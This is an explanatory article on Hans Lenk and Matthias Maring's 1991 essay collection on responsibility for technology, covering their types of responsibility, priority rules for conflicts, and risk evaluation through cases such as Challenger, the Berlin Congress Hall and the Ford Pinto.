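# Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring's "Technikverantwortung" (1991): weighing goods, evaluating risks and codes of conduct

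## What is "Technikverantwortung", and what problem does it address?

*Technikverantwortung* (1991) is a German collection of essays on responsibility for technology, edited by the philosophers Hans Lenk (1935–2024) and Matthias Maring (born 1950). Campus published the 353-page book in Frankfurt, and library catalogues list it as both an essay collection and a conference publication. When Lenk and Maring (1996) returned to the subject in *Technikbewertung*, Lenk was professor of philosophy at the University of Karlsruhe and Maring was an assistant in the same institute.

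The subtitle names three tasks. *Güterabwägung*, the weighing of goods, means deciding which of several conflicting goods, rights or interests takes precedence in a particular case. For example, a region's need for electricity may conflict with preserving the homes that a hydroelectric reservoir would flood. *Risikobewertung* is the evaluation of risks. *Verhaltenskodizes* are codes of conduct, the written rules that a professional association sets for its members.

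Later bibliographies list two of the chapters. Zimmerli's eleven-page chapter, *Verantwortung des Individuums* (1991), discusses the responsibility of the individual, which he presents in the subtitle as the basis of an ethics of technology and science. Lenk wrote the closing chapter, on codes of ethics "between fine appearance and 'hard' everyday reality", according to the bibliography of his work in *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (Mieg, Lenk and Parthey, 2020).

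Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, cited that chapter for the claim that codes must do more than reflect what a profession already thinks, which ties one part of the argument to the volume. Their definition of responsibility, its types, the priority rules and the account of risk appear in companion papers, chiefly those of 1996, 1997 and 2002. The wording dates from those years, but the ideas are older. Lenk (1997), in *Progress, Values, and Responsibility*, described his account of the types as a paraphrase of work going back to 1982, and in 1996 he and Maring traced the main division to a book of 1987.

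### The German debate before 1991

Ten years before the volume appeared, there was little German literature on ethics and technology. In 1981 Lenk reported in *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The challenge of technological power to ethics") that a search for "ethics and technology" found nothing in most databases. The only German book called "Technology and Responsibility" that he could name from the previous decade was by Hans Sachsse, an industrial chemist who had turned to philosophy. He complained that philosophers had mostly withdrawn to the "villa district of the mind". American universities had moved faster. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had begun a three-year project on engineering ethics, and Harvard had made professional ethics a compulsory part of its undergraduate programme.

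In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), translated as *The Imperative of Responsibility* and the best-known German book on the subject, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had given humans the power to affect the future of humanity and of nature. Ethics had dealt mainly with people who live at the same time and near one another, and Jonas wanted it to include future generations and the living world as well. This still leaves open who in particular is responsible for what. In 1997 Lenk cited Jonas for the view that engineers and other technologists share responsibility with others for preventing catastrophes and looking after ecosystems. But he added that nobody can assign total moral responsibility to these individuals, especially for harm they could not have foreseen.

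Philosophers disputed the weighing of goods itself. Robert Spaemann had argued in 1980 that when a technology has irreversible consequences, a weighing of goods must not override an unconditional prohibition, and that the state therefore had to stop nuclear power stations from going into operation. Lenk replied in 1981 that the same strictness would have ruled out the car because of its victims each year, including pedestrians and children. He thought that, realistically, people have to weigh goods, but that they must include the rights and foreseeable interests of later generations and may not endanger those generations' chance of a life fit for human beings. His reply on irreversibility is weaker because it rests on a large assumption. He held that engineers could dismantle the ruins of old reactors, provided somebody had solved the storage of nuclear waste.

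The main division of responsibilities goes back to *Technik und Ethik* (1987), which Lenk edited with Günter Ropohl, another philosopher of technology. In that book, Zimmerli asked whether responsibility changes as technology does (*Wandelt sich die Verantwortung mit dem technischen Wandel?*, 1987), and Lenk wrote about codes of ethics for engineers. Both returned to closely related subjects in the 1991 volume.

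Engineers and politicians were meanwhile arguing about technology assessment, the attempt to foresee and judge what a technology will do to people and their surroundings. The German parliament set up a small office for this in 1990. The German engineers' association, the VDI, adopted a guideline on it in 1991, after twelve years of committee work in which Lenk took part. The guideline lists the values at stake in technical decisions, including functional efficiency, profitability, safety, health, environmental quality and the quality of social life. Lenk and Maring welcomed it in 1996 but found it too abstract to settle any decision. It states that values can conflict but gives no way to resolve these conflicts, and it does not distinguish kinds of responsibility.

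Lenk observed in 1997 that codes of ethics also typically describe the engineer's responsibility as one undivided thing, without mentioning its kinds or the conflicts among them. An engineer can't learn from such a code what to do when she is responsible to two parties who want opposite things. Lenk gave this as his reason for working out a theory of types of responsibility, as a first step towards analysing such conflicts and perhaps helping to resolve them.

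### Responsibility as a relation

The theory starts from the observation that calling an engineer "responsible" leaves out most of what a full statement of responsibility has to include. Lenk and Maring listed six required elements in 2002. The last column of the table below applies them to one of their own examples, an engineer who designs a dam.

| Element | What can fill it | The dam |
|---|---|---|
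| Who | A person or a corporation | The engineer |
| For what | Actions, their consequences, situations, tasks | The design, and what follows if the dam breaks |
| Towards whom | Those with a claim to an account | The client, and the people living below the dam |
| Before which judging body | A person or institution that can judge or punish | Her supervisor, a court, her professional association |
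| By which standard | A norm | The rules for calculating loads, or the duty not to endanger lives |
| In which field | A particular area of responsibility and action | Her professional work on this project |

The number of places in the responsibility relation varies a little from paper to paper. In 1997 Lenk spoke of "at least a five-place relation" and added that the relation must belong to a specific level, such as the moral, the legal or the contractual. The judging body could be a parent, a firm, the state, humankind or God.

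Lenk and Maring drew a further distinction in 1996. An observer can report that somebody bears responsibility, while a judge, or anyone in a judge's position, can also *make* somebody responsible by calling that person to account, possibly for the first time. They therefore treat responsibility as something people ascribe to one another under norms, not as a fact about who caused what. Two investigators may then agree on every physical detail of a dam's collapse and still disagree about responsibility, because one judges by the building contract and the other by the safety of the valley. The scheme shows that they disagree about the standard, but its six elements do not determine which standard ought to count.

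### The types, and one engineer

The most general type is action responsibility, which means answering for the results of what one does or fails to do. Lenk and Maring wrote in 2002 that the designer of a dam answers to her supervisor, her employer, the client or the general public for its technical correctness, safety, cost and feasibility. People usually raise the question of responsibility only once something has gone wrong, such as when a dam breaks because somebody got the structural calculations wrong, worked carelessly or even criminally, or bought cheap material. For this reason, they emphasize the negative side of action responsibility, which covers omissions and the active prevention of accidents. For example, an engineer is responsible for failing to have the rock under the foundations examined.

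Action responsibility by itself is only a form. It connects an agent with an outcome, but more specific norms have to give it content.

Role and task responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job, an office or an assignment. An engineer, for example, owes her employer a sound design, on time and within budget. Her contract states some of these duties, while others, such as loyalty, remain partly informal. If she heads the design office, she also represents the firm, and her own duties become entangled with its corporate responsibility. This is the responsibility of the organisation as such, which Lenk and Maring do not think can be reduced to that of its members.

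Legal responsibility concerns what courts and authorities can enforce, such as damages paid to flooded households or a prosecution for negligence. Lenk and Maring mention it in 2002 but don't develop it.

Universal moral responsibility is responsibility for the well-being of those whom an action affects. It is universal in the sense that it would bind anyone in the engineer's position, regardless of name or contract, not in the sense that everybody is responsible for everything. It covers both direct responsibility towards people whom her decisions immediately put at risk and indirect responsibility for remote consequences, which often also depend on what other people do or neglect. Lenk and Maring use a real case from aviation. In 1972 three inspectors at a factory in Long Beach, California, approved modifications to the cargo door lock of a DC-10 although nobody had carried out the work,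 and in 1974 the airliner crashed near Paris. In 1997 Lenk called the false approval a decisive factor, though not the only one. In his view, the inspectors' distance from the crash in time and place did not free them of moral responsibility for it.

In 2002, Lenk and Maring classed keeping one's contracts and promises, and following the code of one's profession, as also part of universal moral responsibility, so long as no weightier moral norm conflicts with doing so. The dam engineer therefore has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to do what her employer asks, because she has given her word.

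All these types of responsibility can apply to the same drawing. Lenk and Maring insisted in 1996 that the divisions are analytical and often overlap in reality. They held that the typical conflicts of responsibility arise where the types overlap.

### Shared, but not divided

A dam is the work of many people, which raises the question of what happens to moral responsibility when work is shared. A chief engineer can give the load calculations to a junior colleague, who then becomes responsible for them, but her own responsibility for the task does not necessarily end there, as Lenk and Maring noted in 2002. She cannot pass on her moral responsibility at all. Lenk wrote in 1997 that engineers have moral responsibilities they cannot leave "in the cloakroom". An order does not generally excuse the person who carries it out either.

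Suppose ten signatories owe ten million marks in damages after a collapse. A court can charge them one million each, and once they have paid, the debt is gone. Lenk and Maring did not object to dividing compensation in this way. Moral responsibility for the deaths, however, cannot be divided into tenths. Several people can share it, each bearing it fully or in part, but it does not dissolve as the number of participants grows. The rival view treats responsibility like a pie, which would let a firm make it vanish by involving more people. Lenk and Maring call this error "ethical dilutionism" in "A Pie-Model of Moral Responsibility?", an English essay published the same year as *Technikverantwortung*.

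In their 1996 paper, Lenk and Maring took a second consideration from the philosopher John Ladd. Blame and punishment fall on particular parties and exclude others, so finding the culprit tends to excuse everyone else. Moral responsibility typically looks ahead, and more people can come to share it, because it concerns another person's well-being. The villagers' claim to a safe dam does not shrink because ten engineers are working on the project.

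The consequence for the firm is hard to accept, which counts against the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie. But Lenk and Maring offer little proof that co-responsibility persists. Lenk introduced the point in 1997 with the words "I assume", and in 2002 he and Maring called it "intuitively justified". They also held that moral responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge, so that the chief engineer may bear more of it than the draughtsman. They wanted to express this in comparisons, not percentages. Their position is consistent, because responsibility can vary in degree without being divided into shares, but it gives little guidance on how much remains for the person at the bottom of the hierarchy.

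### When duties collide

That person may face the hardest choice of all. Suppose a manager at a chemical works tells an employee to empty drums of waste into the river at night. The employee's role responsibility favours obeying, because he has agreed to follow instructions, the firm expects loyalty, and his family may live on his wage. His universal moral responsibility to the people who drink and fish downstream favours refusing, though keeping a contract has moral weight too. He will also bear the action responsibility, whoever gave the order, because he is the one tipping the drums. The law probably forbids the dumping, but knowing that does not settle how much he must risk to see the law obeyed.

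Lenk and Maring raised this conflict for engineers in 2002, asking whether loyalty to the firm or concern for one's own career should override moral co-responsibility for public safety. Lenk had given part of an answer in 1997: the engineer need not become a martyr and lose her job, but she may not close her eyes and carry out unethical or unlawful orders. By that standard, the employee must leave the drums where they are. It is much less clear whether he must also warn the town, knowing that the firm will dismiss him for it. A typology cannot settle this because it only identifies which duties conflict. Lenk and Maring's priority rules, which generally place universal moral responsibility above role and task responsibility, are meant for such conflicts.

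## How do the priority rules settle conflicts between responsibilities?

The rule that forbids the employee to empty his drums of chemical waste into the river belongs to a list that grew over the years. *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, a project report by Lenk and Maring whose latest references date from 1992, sets out ten rules. Lenk and Maring had fifteen by 2002, and Lenk's essays of 2009 and 2020 have twenty. The list of ten is the closest in date to *Technikverantwortung*.

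### The fifteen rules of 2002

In plain words, the list of 2002 runs as follows:

1. Each person's basic legal and moral rights come first, and no gain in utility overrides them.
2. A compromise must give equal weight to the interests of everyone involved.
3. After considering everyone's rights, choose the solution that does the least damage or brings the greatest benefit to all.
4. Only then weigh benefits against possible harm. In general, rights come before avoiding harm, and avoiding harm comes before benefit.
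5. Where a conflict has no practical solution, look for a fair compromise that spreads burdens and benefits roughly equally, or in a proportion one can justify.
6. General moral responsibility comes before limited, non-moral obligations.
7. Universal moral responsibility generally comes before role and task responsibility.
8. Direct moral responsibility usually comes before indirect responsibility for remote consequences, but the size and duration of those consequences can change this.
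9. Personal moral responsibility comes before the secondary responsibility of a corporation.
10. The common good comes before all particular interests.
11. Safety comes before technical function and economy.
12. Local, regional, continental and global effects on the environment need separate attention. Environmental compatibility is paramount where a whole ecological system depends on it.
13. Urgent ecological needs come before economic benefit.
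14. Compatibility with human beings and society comes before compatibility with nature, though people should try to find sensible compromises. It also comes before efficiency and utility.
15. Concrete humanity comes before abstract requirements and formal universal principles.

The first ten rules are nearly the same as in the project report, which quoted the safety principle of the German standard DIN 31000 after its list without numbering it. That principle became rule 11 in 2002, and the four rules after it were new. Rules 1 to 10 mostly rank claims and kinds of responsibility, while rules 11 to 14 rank things that a technical project can damage or promote.

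"Concrete humanity" in rule 15 is Lenk's term for humane regard for the particular person and situation. In 2002 Lenk and Maring gave the example of an intensive care doctor who must decide whether a measure is still reasonable for a patient. She has general duties under medical ethics, but she also has to consider what the treatment would mean for that patient.

### Weighing goods step by step

Lenk and Maring adapted the first four rules from *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985) by the American business ethicist Patricia Werhane. In his essay on engineers in *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie*, edited by Maring (2009), Lenk listed the moral rights Werhane had in mind: the rights to equal consideration, to security and subsistence, to life, to freedom from torture, to liberty (including autonomy and privacy) and to private property. Lenk and Maring call such rights "predistributive".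 People hold them before anyone shares out benefits and burdens, so nobody may trade them away to increase the total benefit.

These four rules turn the weighing of goods into a procedure. A decision-maker first sorts what is at stake into rights, harms and benefits. She rules out any option that violates somebody's basic rights merely to produce a benefit. She then compares the harms of the remaining options, and looks at the benefits last. She therefore mostly weighs rights against other rights and harms against other harms. This is the main difference from an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, in which small savings for a million customers can add up to outweigh one customer's life.

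When two equally basic rights conflict, the procedure doesn't rank one above the other, so rules 2 and 5 require a compromise. Compromise works for land, money or noise, which people can divide or compensate for, but it works badly when a life is at stake.

### How an order can have exceptions

In 2002 Lenk and Maring described the rules as sequential but valid only prima facie, so that a higher and more binding moral obligation can override them. These descriptions are compatible if the sequence sets the order in which to ask the questions and "prima facie" means that each answer is provisional. Someone who wants to put a job before a general moral duty then has to name a weightier obligation that justifies it. For example, a lifeguard may let a stranger with a sprained ankle wait because swimmers' lives depend on her staying at her post.

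Rule 1 is harder to reconcile with this account because the 2002 text gives basic rights "absolute priority". The most sensible reading is that basic rights always take priority over utility but not always over other people's rights. Lenk and Maring did not say this explicitly. They also did not say which obligations count as "higher and more binding", so a manager can always claim that some obligation qualifies.

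### The *Challenger* launch

Lenk and Maring opened their 2002 paper with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, and Lenk described it in more detail in Maring's collection. Neither text applies the rules to the case one by one, but the case is a good test of them.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the shuttle's booster rockets, had long considered the rubber sealing rings a weak point, especially in the cold. On the evening before the launch, with low temperatures forecast, the project leader Allan McDonald and the sealing expert Roger Boisjoly argued against launching. They repeated the warning in a telephone conference with NASA, whose project manager, Larry Mulloy, pressed for a launch and replied that there was no temperature limit for launches. During a break in the call, Robert Lund, a senior engineer who shared the doubts, took them to his superior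 Jerry Mason, also an engineer. Mason ended the discussion by telling him to stop thinking as an engineer and "put on your management hat". Lund then agreed to the launch, and Mulloy passed the firm's approval to his superiors without mentioning the objections. The next day a brittle ring failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff, killing all seven astronauts.

Rule 1 alone counts against launching. Seven lives depended on the seals, while Lenk saw mainly economic interests in favor of a launch, and such interests do not outweigh a right to life. Astronauts may accept danger when they take the job, but people can accept only the dangers they know about, and this warning did not even reach Mulloy's superiors. Under Rule 2, the crew's interests also had to count for as much as those of NASA or the firm.

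The wording of rule 3 could support either postponing the launch or going ahead. Postponing does the least damage, since a delay only wastes time and money, while a failed seal would kill people. However, the rule also permits the solution with the greatest benefit to all, so a manager who thought a failure very unlikely could have used it to defend the launch. Rule 4 removes that defence by putting the avoidance of harm before benefit.

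The rules about kinds of responsibility apply to Lund. With his remark, Mason invited him to exchange the role of engineer for that of manager, but rule 7 puts Lund's universal moral responsibility above both roles. Under rule 9, he also couldn't treat the approval as purely the firm's act. Rule 8 supports the same conclusion because the danger was immediate and threatened identifiable people, and so does rule 11, which puts safety first. The ecological rules don't apply to the case.

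The case looks clearer in hindsight than it did before the launch, when the engineers had good reasons for alarm but did not know that the seal would fail. Every launch endangers its crew, so rule 1 would forbid all of them if it ruled out any risk to life. The verdict therefore depends on how large a risk is acceptable and who may accept it, and none of the fifteen rules settles either question.

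### An invented dam

In the *Challenger* case nearly all the applicable rules agree. For a harder case, suppose a government plans a dam that would flood a valley and displace 2,000 villagers within three years. The dam would replace a coal-fired power station and cut emissions for eighty years. Engineers have also designed a lower dam, which would displace 300 people but leave the coal station running at half power.

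If cheaper electricity were the only argument for the dam, rule 1 would protect the villagers, because their subsistence, liberty and property are at stake and a gain in utility can't override those. But emissions endanger the lives and livelihoods of other people too, many of them not yet born, so there are rights on both sides. Rule 2 stops the government from discounting the villagers for being few and poor, but it doesn't determine who should give way.

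Rule 3 requires the option that does the least damage. The government would have to compare the certain loss of 2,000 homes with a slight reduction in a worldwide danger, and the rules contain no common measure for the two. Rule 8 favours the villagers because the government would be acting on them directly. But it makes an exception for remote consequences that are large and long-lasting, and supporters of the dam would cite that exception.

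The ecological rules seem to contradict each other here. Under rule 12, environmental compatibility is paramount where a whole system, such as the climate, depends on it, which favours the high dam. Lenk added a reference to the climate crisis to this rule in his essay in the yearbook that Mieg and colleagues edited in 2020. Rule 14 puts people and society before nature, which seems to favour the village.

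Rules 12 and 14 can be reconciled if rule 12 is about damage so extensive that human life depends on preventing it, and rule 14 is about smaller conflicts, such as one between a hospital extension and the habitat of a rare beetle. Lenk came close to this reading in 2020, when he wrote that responsibility for people comes first in an emergency but that human and ecological compatibility are closely connected in the end. But this reading doesn't help the government decide. If climate damage also harms people, rule 14 no longer favours the villagers in particular, and the government must again weigh some people's rights against other people's.

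The remaining option is the fair compromise of rule 5. The government could choose the lower dam, or it could build the high one, give the villagers a say in where they resettle, and pay them a share of the income from the electricity. Under rule 15, officials should find out how the people in the valley live before deciding, because equally good land may allow a young farmer to start again but cannot compensate an old woman who wants to be buried beside her husband.

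In this case the list excludes flooding the valley merely for cheap power and, if the ecological need is urgent, keeping the coal station merely because coal is cheaper. It does not settle which of the two dams to choose. This roughly matches the project report, in which Lenk and Maring hoped that types and rules together would bring conflicts closer to a solution but did not expect isolated, ready-made answers.

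### Later versions and remaining tensions

Lenk's later lists fix some of the weaknesses but introduce a few new ones. The table shows the most important changes.

| Rule | 2002 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Least damage or greatest benefit | Least damage | Least damage |
| 10 | Common good before all particular interests | Common good before particular non-moral interests | As in 2009 |
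| 13 | Urgent ecological needs before economic benefit | Much as in 2002 | Ecological compatibility before economic benefit, except in immediate emergencies |
| 16 to 19 | Not in the list | What suits people before what is merely expedient; future generations; freedom in planning; open options | Largely as in 2009, with more on sustainable development |
| 20 | Not in the list | Personal judgement guided by concrete humanity | Freedom and minimum living conditions for future generations |

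The change to rule 3 is a clear improvement. The words "or maximises the utility" in the 2002 version brought benefit into rule 3, although it was not supposed to count until rule 4. Lenk put the harm-only sentence in quotation marks in 2009, so it may be closer to Werhane, and the reference to utility may have been added in the English lists. Rule 4 is still a problem because its first sentence is an instruction to weigh benefits against harm, whereas its summary ranks avoiding harm above benefit. If avoiding harm always came first, there would be nothing to weigh, so the two sentences are compatible only if the ranking is a strong presumption that a very large benefit can overcome when the harm is trivial.

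Rule 10 also needed correcting because the 2002 version, taken literally, puts the common good above any particular interest, including a villager's interest in staying alive. Only rule 1's higher rank prevents this. Lenk limited rule 10 to non-moral interests, which made clear that public need for a road or a power station doesn't cancel anyone's rights.

The new rule 13 substantially changes when ecology takes priority. In the 2009 version, ecological need outranked economic benefit where that need was urgent, and the rule did not address ordinary pollution. In the 2020 version, ecological compatibility comes first by default, and "urgency" refers to human needs. Lenk's examples are famines, epidemics and humanitarian catastrophes. A factory that slowly degrades a lake would fall under the 2020 rule but not the 2009 one. However, Lenk did not make this change throughout the 2020 essay.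 A page after the new list, it still uses the older formula, in which ecology comes first when matters are urgent.

Rule 15 is the most troubling because the list consists largely of general principles. If concrete humanity outranks universal principles, it could also outrank the rights in rule 1. An inspector might, for example, hide a colleague's faulty safety test because the man has three children and would lose his job. This would be humane to the colleague, but it would put strangers who rely on the equipment at risk.

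Lenk replied in 2009 that concrete humanity is not a formal rule like the others. He called it at most a "metarule", a reminder not to lose sight of human beings when applying general principles. Someone applying it would consider the strangers as well as the colleague, because they are particular people too. This makes rule 15 less dangerous, but also less of a priority rule. Lenk accepted this, writing that concrete humanity can't be pressed into formal demands and depends on the situation, the period and the natural and social surroundings. Its application therefore relies on a person's judgement, which may be poor.

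Adding rules does not necessarily add guidance. Lenk remarked in 2009 that the safety rule could simply follow from rules 3 and 4. Rule 20 in that year's list also largely repeats rule 15. He called the list provisional and thought it could help people justify decisions for which they are personally responsible. In 2002 Lenk and Maring had also written that "much work remains to be done in this area".

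### When engineers know what comes first

A ranking of responsibilities helps only people who can act on it. Günter Ropohl, Lenk's co-editor on *Technik und Ethik*, examined this problem in a chapter of Maring's collection. He does not discuss the priority rules there, but the chapter raises a serious difficulty for rule 7.

Ropohl began with the Berlin Congress Hall, whose roof partly collapsed in May 1980, killing one person and injuring four. An engineer who had played a leading part in its construction had recognised in 1973 that the building needed repairs. He told his firm's board several times, in person and in writing. The firm told him to keep quiet, the atmosphere at work deteriorated, and he took early retirement under a settlement in a labour court. Loyalty to the firm and to his profession kept him from alerting the public.

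Rule 7 ranks the safety of visitors above that loyalty, and the engineer seems to have understood this well enough to risk his career. But he lacked a neutral body that could have intervened discreetly. Ropohl listed further limits on what one engineer can do. Engineers often work under great time pressure, know only part of a project and cannot foresee every use of a product. Most are also employees, bound by their employer's instructions and by confidentiality.

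German labour law at the time gave only partial protection to employees who refused work for reasons of conscience. The Federal Labour Court had upheld the right of doctors at a pharmaceutical company to refuse to test a radiation drug that might be used in a nuclear war. But an employer could still dismiss someone who refused if it had no other work to offer. A right of refusal would not have helped the engineer in the Congress Hall case, because the firm's fault was an omission and there was no task to refuse.

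Ropohl also doubted that role responsibility belongs in ethics at all, because the Mafia has well-defined roles and tasks too. If he is right, rule 7 is true but nearly trivial, since it ranks a moral duty above something with no moral standing of its own. Lenk and Maring give the rule more substance by holding that keeping a contract has some moral weight, so an employee who disobeys sets aside one moral reason for a stronger one. This describes the Congress Hall engineer better, because his loyalty clearly meant more to him than a job description.

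Neither view settles how much he had to sacrifice. A useful distinction here is between moral rules, which are obligatory, and moral ideals, which are virtues. In 2002 Lenk and Maring cited a 1985 article on it by John W. Hennessey and Bernard Gert, and said that guidelines for conflicts should observe it. On that basis, not emptying the drums into the river would be an obligation. Warning the town at the cost of one's livelihood might be an ideal, or it might become an obligation once enough lives depend on it. The fifteen rules do not make this distinction. They rank the people downstream above the employee's firm, but do not specify how much he must sacrifice for them.

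## How should technical risks be evaluated, and who answers for them?

The *Challenger* case left open the question of how large a risk is acceptable, which arises with every technology. Lenk approached it through Albert Schweitzer's remark that people cannot answer for a technology they cannot control. In his 2009 essay in Maring's collection, Lenk called this too crude. Absolute safety is impossible, so anyone who insisted on it would have to give up technology, with catastrophic results for food and energy supplies. He thought people can, and sometimes must, answer for a technology they control relatively well.

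Lenk also complained that politicians and engineers tend to treat technical backups as sufficient. The American government had spent or planned to spend billions on missile defence, yet official testers who tried to smuggle weapons onto aircraft succeeded 68 percent of the time. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the workers on duty had too little training to judge the danger, and nobody had properly studied how poisonous the escaping gas was. Lenk attributed 80 percent of such disasters to "human error". That label is misleading if it refers only to the workers, because the firm had decided how to train them. Lenk preferred Ropohl's term "socio-technical system", which covers a machine and the people and institutions around it. Banse (1993) likewise held in *Risiko*, a survey of German-language research, that technical means alone cannot remove the risks of technology.

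### Safety before economy

The standard DIN 31000 contains the best-known German rule on the subject. In the wording Lenk quoted, designers should prefer the solution that achieves the protective goal in the technically sensible and most economical way, but in case of doubt, safety requirements take precedence over economic considerations. Designers may therefore consider cost from the start. For example, a designer may choose the cheaper of two guards for a worker's hands if both protect equally well, but not if she doubts that the cheaper one does.

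The rule depends on a protective goal that somebody has already set. It doesn't determine whether a machine may injure one user in ten thousand or one in a million. Lenk added that firms often reverse the order in practice, rushing products to market to beat their competitors even when lives depend on those products.

VDI 3780, the engineers' guideline on technology assessment, covers other values as well as safety. Lenk and Maring explained in 1996 that, under the guideline, one value may rank above another, serve as a means to it, or compete with it. A stronger fuel tank, for instance, serves safety but conflicts with profitability. Since the guideline doesn't settle such conflicts, Lenk and Maring wanted society to do so through votes, consensus-building or regulated political and legal disputes, using explicit standards for setting priorities.

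Lenk and Maring also drew on the guideline to address who should assess a technology. No single specialist can do it, so they wanted industry, state funding bodies, universities and engineering associations all to take part, and affected citizens to have a say in local projects. The assessment should continue from the first plans until the product goes out of service. Ropohl, whom they cited, proposed that engineers and firms assess what they can, and that the state step in when they cannot solve a problem that matters for the common good. He estimated that more than three quarters of technical development takes place in business and industry, so it makes sense to start there. But this relies on firms to be honest about risks that cost them money to remove.

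### The Ford Pinto calculation

The theologian Höhn explained in *Technikethik als Risikoethik* (1996) that insurers and engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing ten million marks counts as 10,000 marks a year. A cost-benefit analyst compares this sum with the cost of preventing the accident.

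Lenk and Maring reprinted a notorious calculation of this kind from the business ethicist W. Michael Hoffman and attributed it to Ford. It concerned a safety improvement costing 11 dollars per vehicle, and they linked it to the Pinto, a small car that Ford built from 1971. The table adds the subtotals.

| Item | Number | Dollars each | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning | 180 | 200,000 | 36.0 |
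| Injuries | 180 | 67,000 | 12.1 |
| Destroyed cars | 2,100 | 700 | 1.5 |
| **Benefit of preventing them** | | | **49.5** |
| Cars to improve | 11 million | 11 | 121.0 |
| Light trucks to improve | 1.5 million | 11 | 16.5 |
| **Cost** | | | **137.5** |

By this calculation, doing nothing was 88 million dollars cheaper. The improvement would have paid for itself only if it had cost less than four dollars per vehicle.

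Lenk retold the story in Maring's collection, with details that need correcting. He wrote that rear-end collisions tore open the Pinto's tank, and that Ford refused to fit an 11-dollar plastic buffer because it assumed an average of 180 deaths a year. The 11 dollars and the 180 deaths match the table, but the 1996 version gives no period for the deaths. More importantly, the calculation covers 12.5 million vehicles, including light trucks, so the 180 deaths are an estimate for a far larger fleet than the Pintos alone.

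Lenk's other figures are even less plausible and should not be treated as facts about the Pinto. He put the death toll at around 9,000 in four years, or 2,250 a year, more than twelve times the estimate for the whole fleet. He also wrote that Ford had delivered almost twenty million of these small cars by 1977, though the table lists only 11 million cars of all kinds.

The errors matter less to the moral argument than one might expect, because Lenk and Maring made two separate criticisms in 1996. One was that Ford had miscalculated because there were many more accidents than it assumed, which better data would correct. The same method would have favoured the improvement if Ford had counted about 500 deaths, with injuries and burnt cars rising in proportion, or if it had valued each life at roughly 690,000 dollars. Courts can push firms towards such improvements. Lenk mentioned a 1999 California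 verdict that ordered General Motors to pay 4.9 billion dollars after a comparable collision severely injured six people, although he noted reports of a large reduction on appeal.

They also criticized the calculation for disregarding people's rights to life, bodily integrity and health. This criticism applies whatever the numbers are. A firm that improves the tank only because damages have become expensive makes the right decision, but it still treats a customer's death as one cost among others.

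### How small a risk is small enough?

Ford's calculation treated the improvement as justified only if it saved money. Lenk and Maring put rights before harm and harm before utility, so the firm would instead have to justify leaving the improvement out, and saving money would not be a good enough reason.

The firm is also responsible for the risk it creates before anyone is hurt. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, considered a proposal by the philosopher Paul Thompson that imposing a risk on someone is itself an act for which one is responsible. A manufacturer that knowingly sells a dangerous car would then be answerable to all its drivers, including the majority who never have an accident. This helps explain the complaint against Ford, because the drivers could hardly consent to a danger they had not heard of.

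But Lenk and Maring leave a serious gap, because they give no threshold below which benefits may be weighed against a risk of death, and no method for finding one. In the table, 180 deaths among 12.5 million vehicles come to about one death per 70,000 vehicles. Suppose the right to life forbids a firm to accept that risk to save 11 dollars. Suppose also that another part costs 500 dollars and would prevent one death per ten million vehicles. A firm that leaves this part out is also exposing people to a risk of death to save money, but a rule against all such risks would put an end to cars, so at some point benefits must be allowed to count.

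Lenk and Maring came closest to an answer in 1996, when they accused Ford of ignoring the difference between a fundamental defect and degrees of safety. This distinction could support a rule that manufacturers must repair defects whatever the cost but may weigh the cost of further improvements. However, whether a fuel tank is defective depends on how violent a collision it should survive, which is the original question. Lenk and Maring also noted that disputes over risk assessment are about whether, when the probability of damage is minimal, the risk or the size of the damage alone should be decisive, but they did not choose between the two.

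Other German writers on risk took up this point. Höhn argued that multiplying probability by damage fails for enormous but very unlikely accidents. The formula also leaves out whether the damage is reversible and how long it lasts. He adopted the "limitability postulate" of the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, which rules out any action whose consequences are in principle unlimited. An estimate of one accident in 10,000 years does not exclude an accident in the first year. Unlike the priority rules, the postulate sets a limit, though on the extent of the damage and not on its probability. It would not have stopped the sale of a car with a weak fuel tank, since a burning car kills a limited number of people, so individual rights are still needed for that case.

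Höhn followed Jonas in giving the bad prognosis priority over the good one when experts disagree and time is short, provided that keeping things as they are would not cause more irreparable harm than the failure of the new project. This condition is essential because omissions can also be risky and need their own ethical justification, as Wagner (2003) pointed out in *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos*. For example, a health authority that blocks a new drug for fear of side effects also answers for the patients who die without it.

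Höhn's final test, which draws on the theologian Wilhelm Korff, permits an action only if its harmful side effects have been reduced as far as possible and the remaining harm is smaller than the harm of doing nothing. This is easier to apply than a bare appeal to caution, and like Lenk and Maring, it puts avoiding harm above gaining further benefit. However, it again involves adding up harm to different people, which basic rights were supposed to restrict.

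### Harm that nobody causes alone

Ford knew what it was selling and to whom, but much environmental damage is not caused by a single party that knows what it is doing. In 2002, Lenk and Maring illustrated this difficulty with a story, possibly untrue, from the economist W. A. Jöhr. The wine-growers of a village wanted to thank their clergyman with a barrel of wine, and each agreed to contribute two litres of his best. At the celebration, the first glass from the barrel was pure water, because every grower had contributed water instead.

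Presumably each had reasoned that nobody would notice two litres of water among so much wine, and each would have been right if the others had kept their word. This is a social trap, in which choices that are rational for each person harm everyone. The same thing happens when fishermen empty a common fishing ground or drivers fill a road. Appeals to good will do little to prevent it, because anyone who behaves well alone loses out and changes almost nothing.

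A factory's emissions may be harmless by themselves and below the legal limit, but combined with those of other factories they can cause cumulative damage, which builds up from many small contributions, or synergetic damage, in which substances reinforce one another's effects. Lenk gave the example of Europe's forests dying from acid rain and erosion. Unlike the wine-growers, who had all broken a promise, a factory that stays below the limit has broken no rule, so no culprit can be identified in the usual way.

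Lenk looked to the law for remedies. He wrote that since the mercury poisoning at Minamata, Japanese law had attributed damage to nearby polluters according to their statistical contribution, and had required a firm under suspicion to prove that its emissions were harmless. This helps victims who could never trace the pollution to a particular source. Lenk acknowledged the drawback that a polluter close to the damage did not necessarily cause it.

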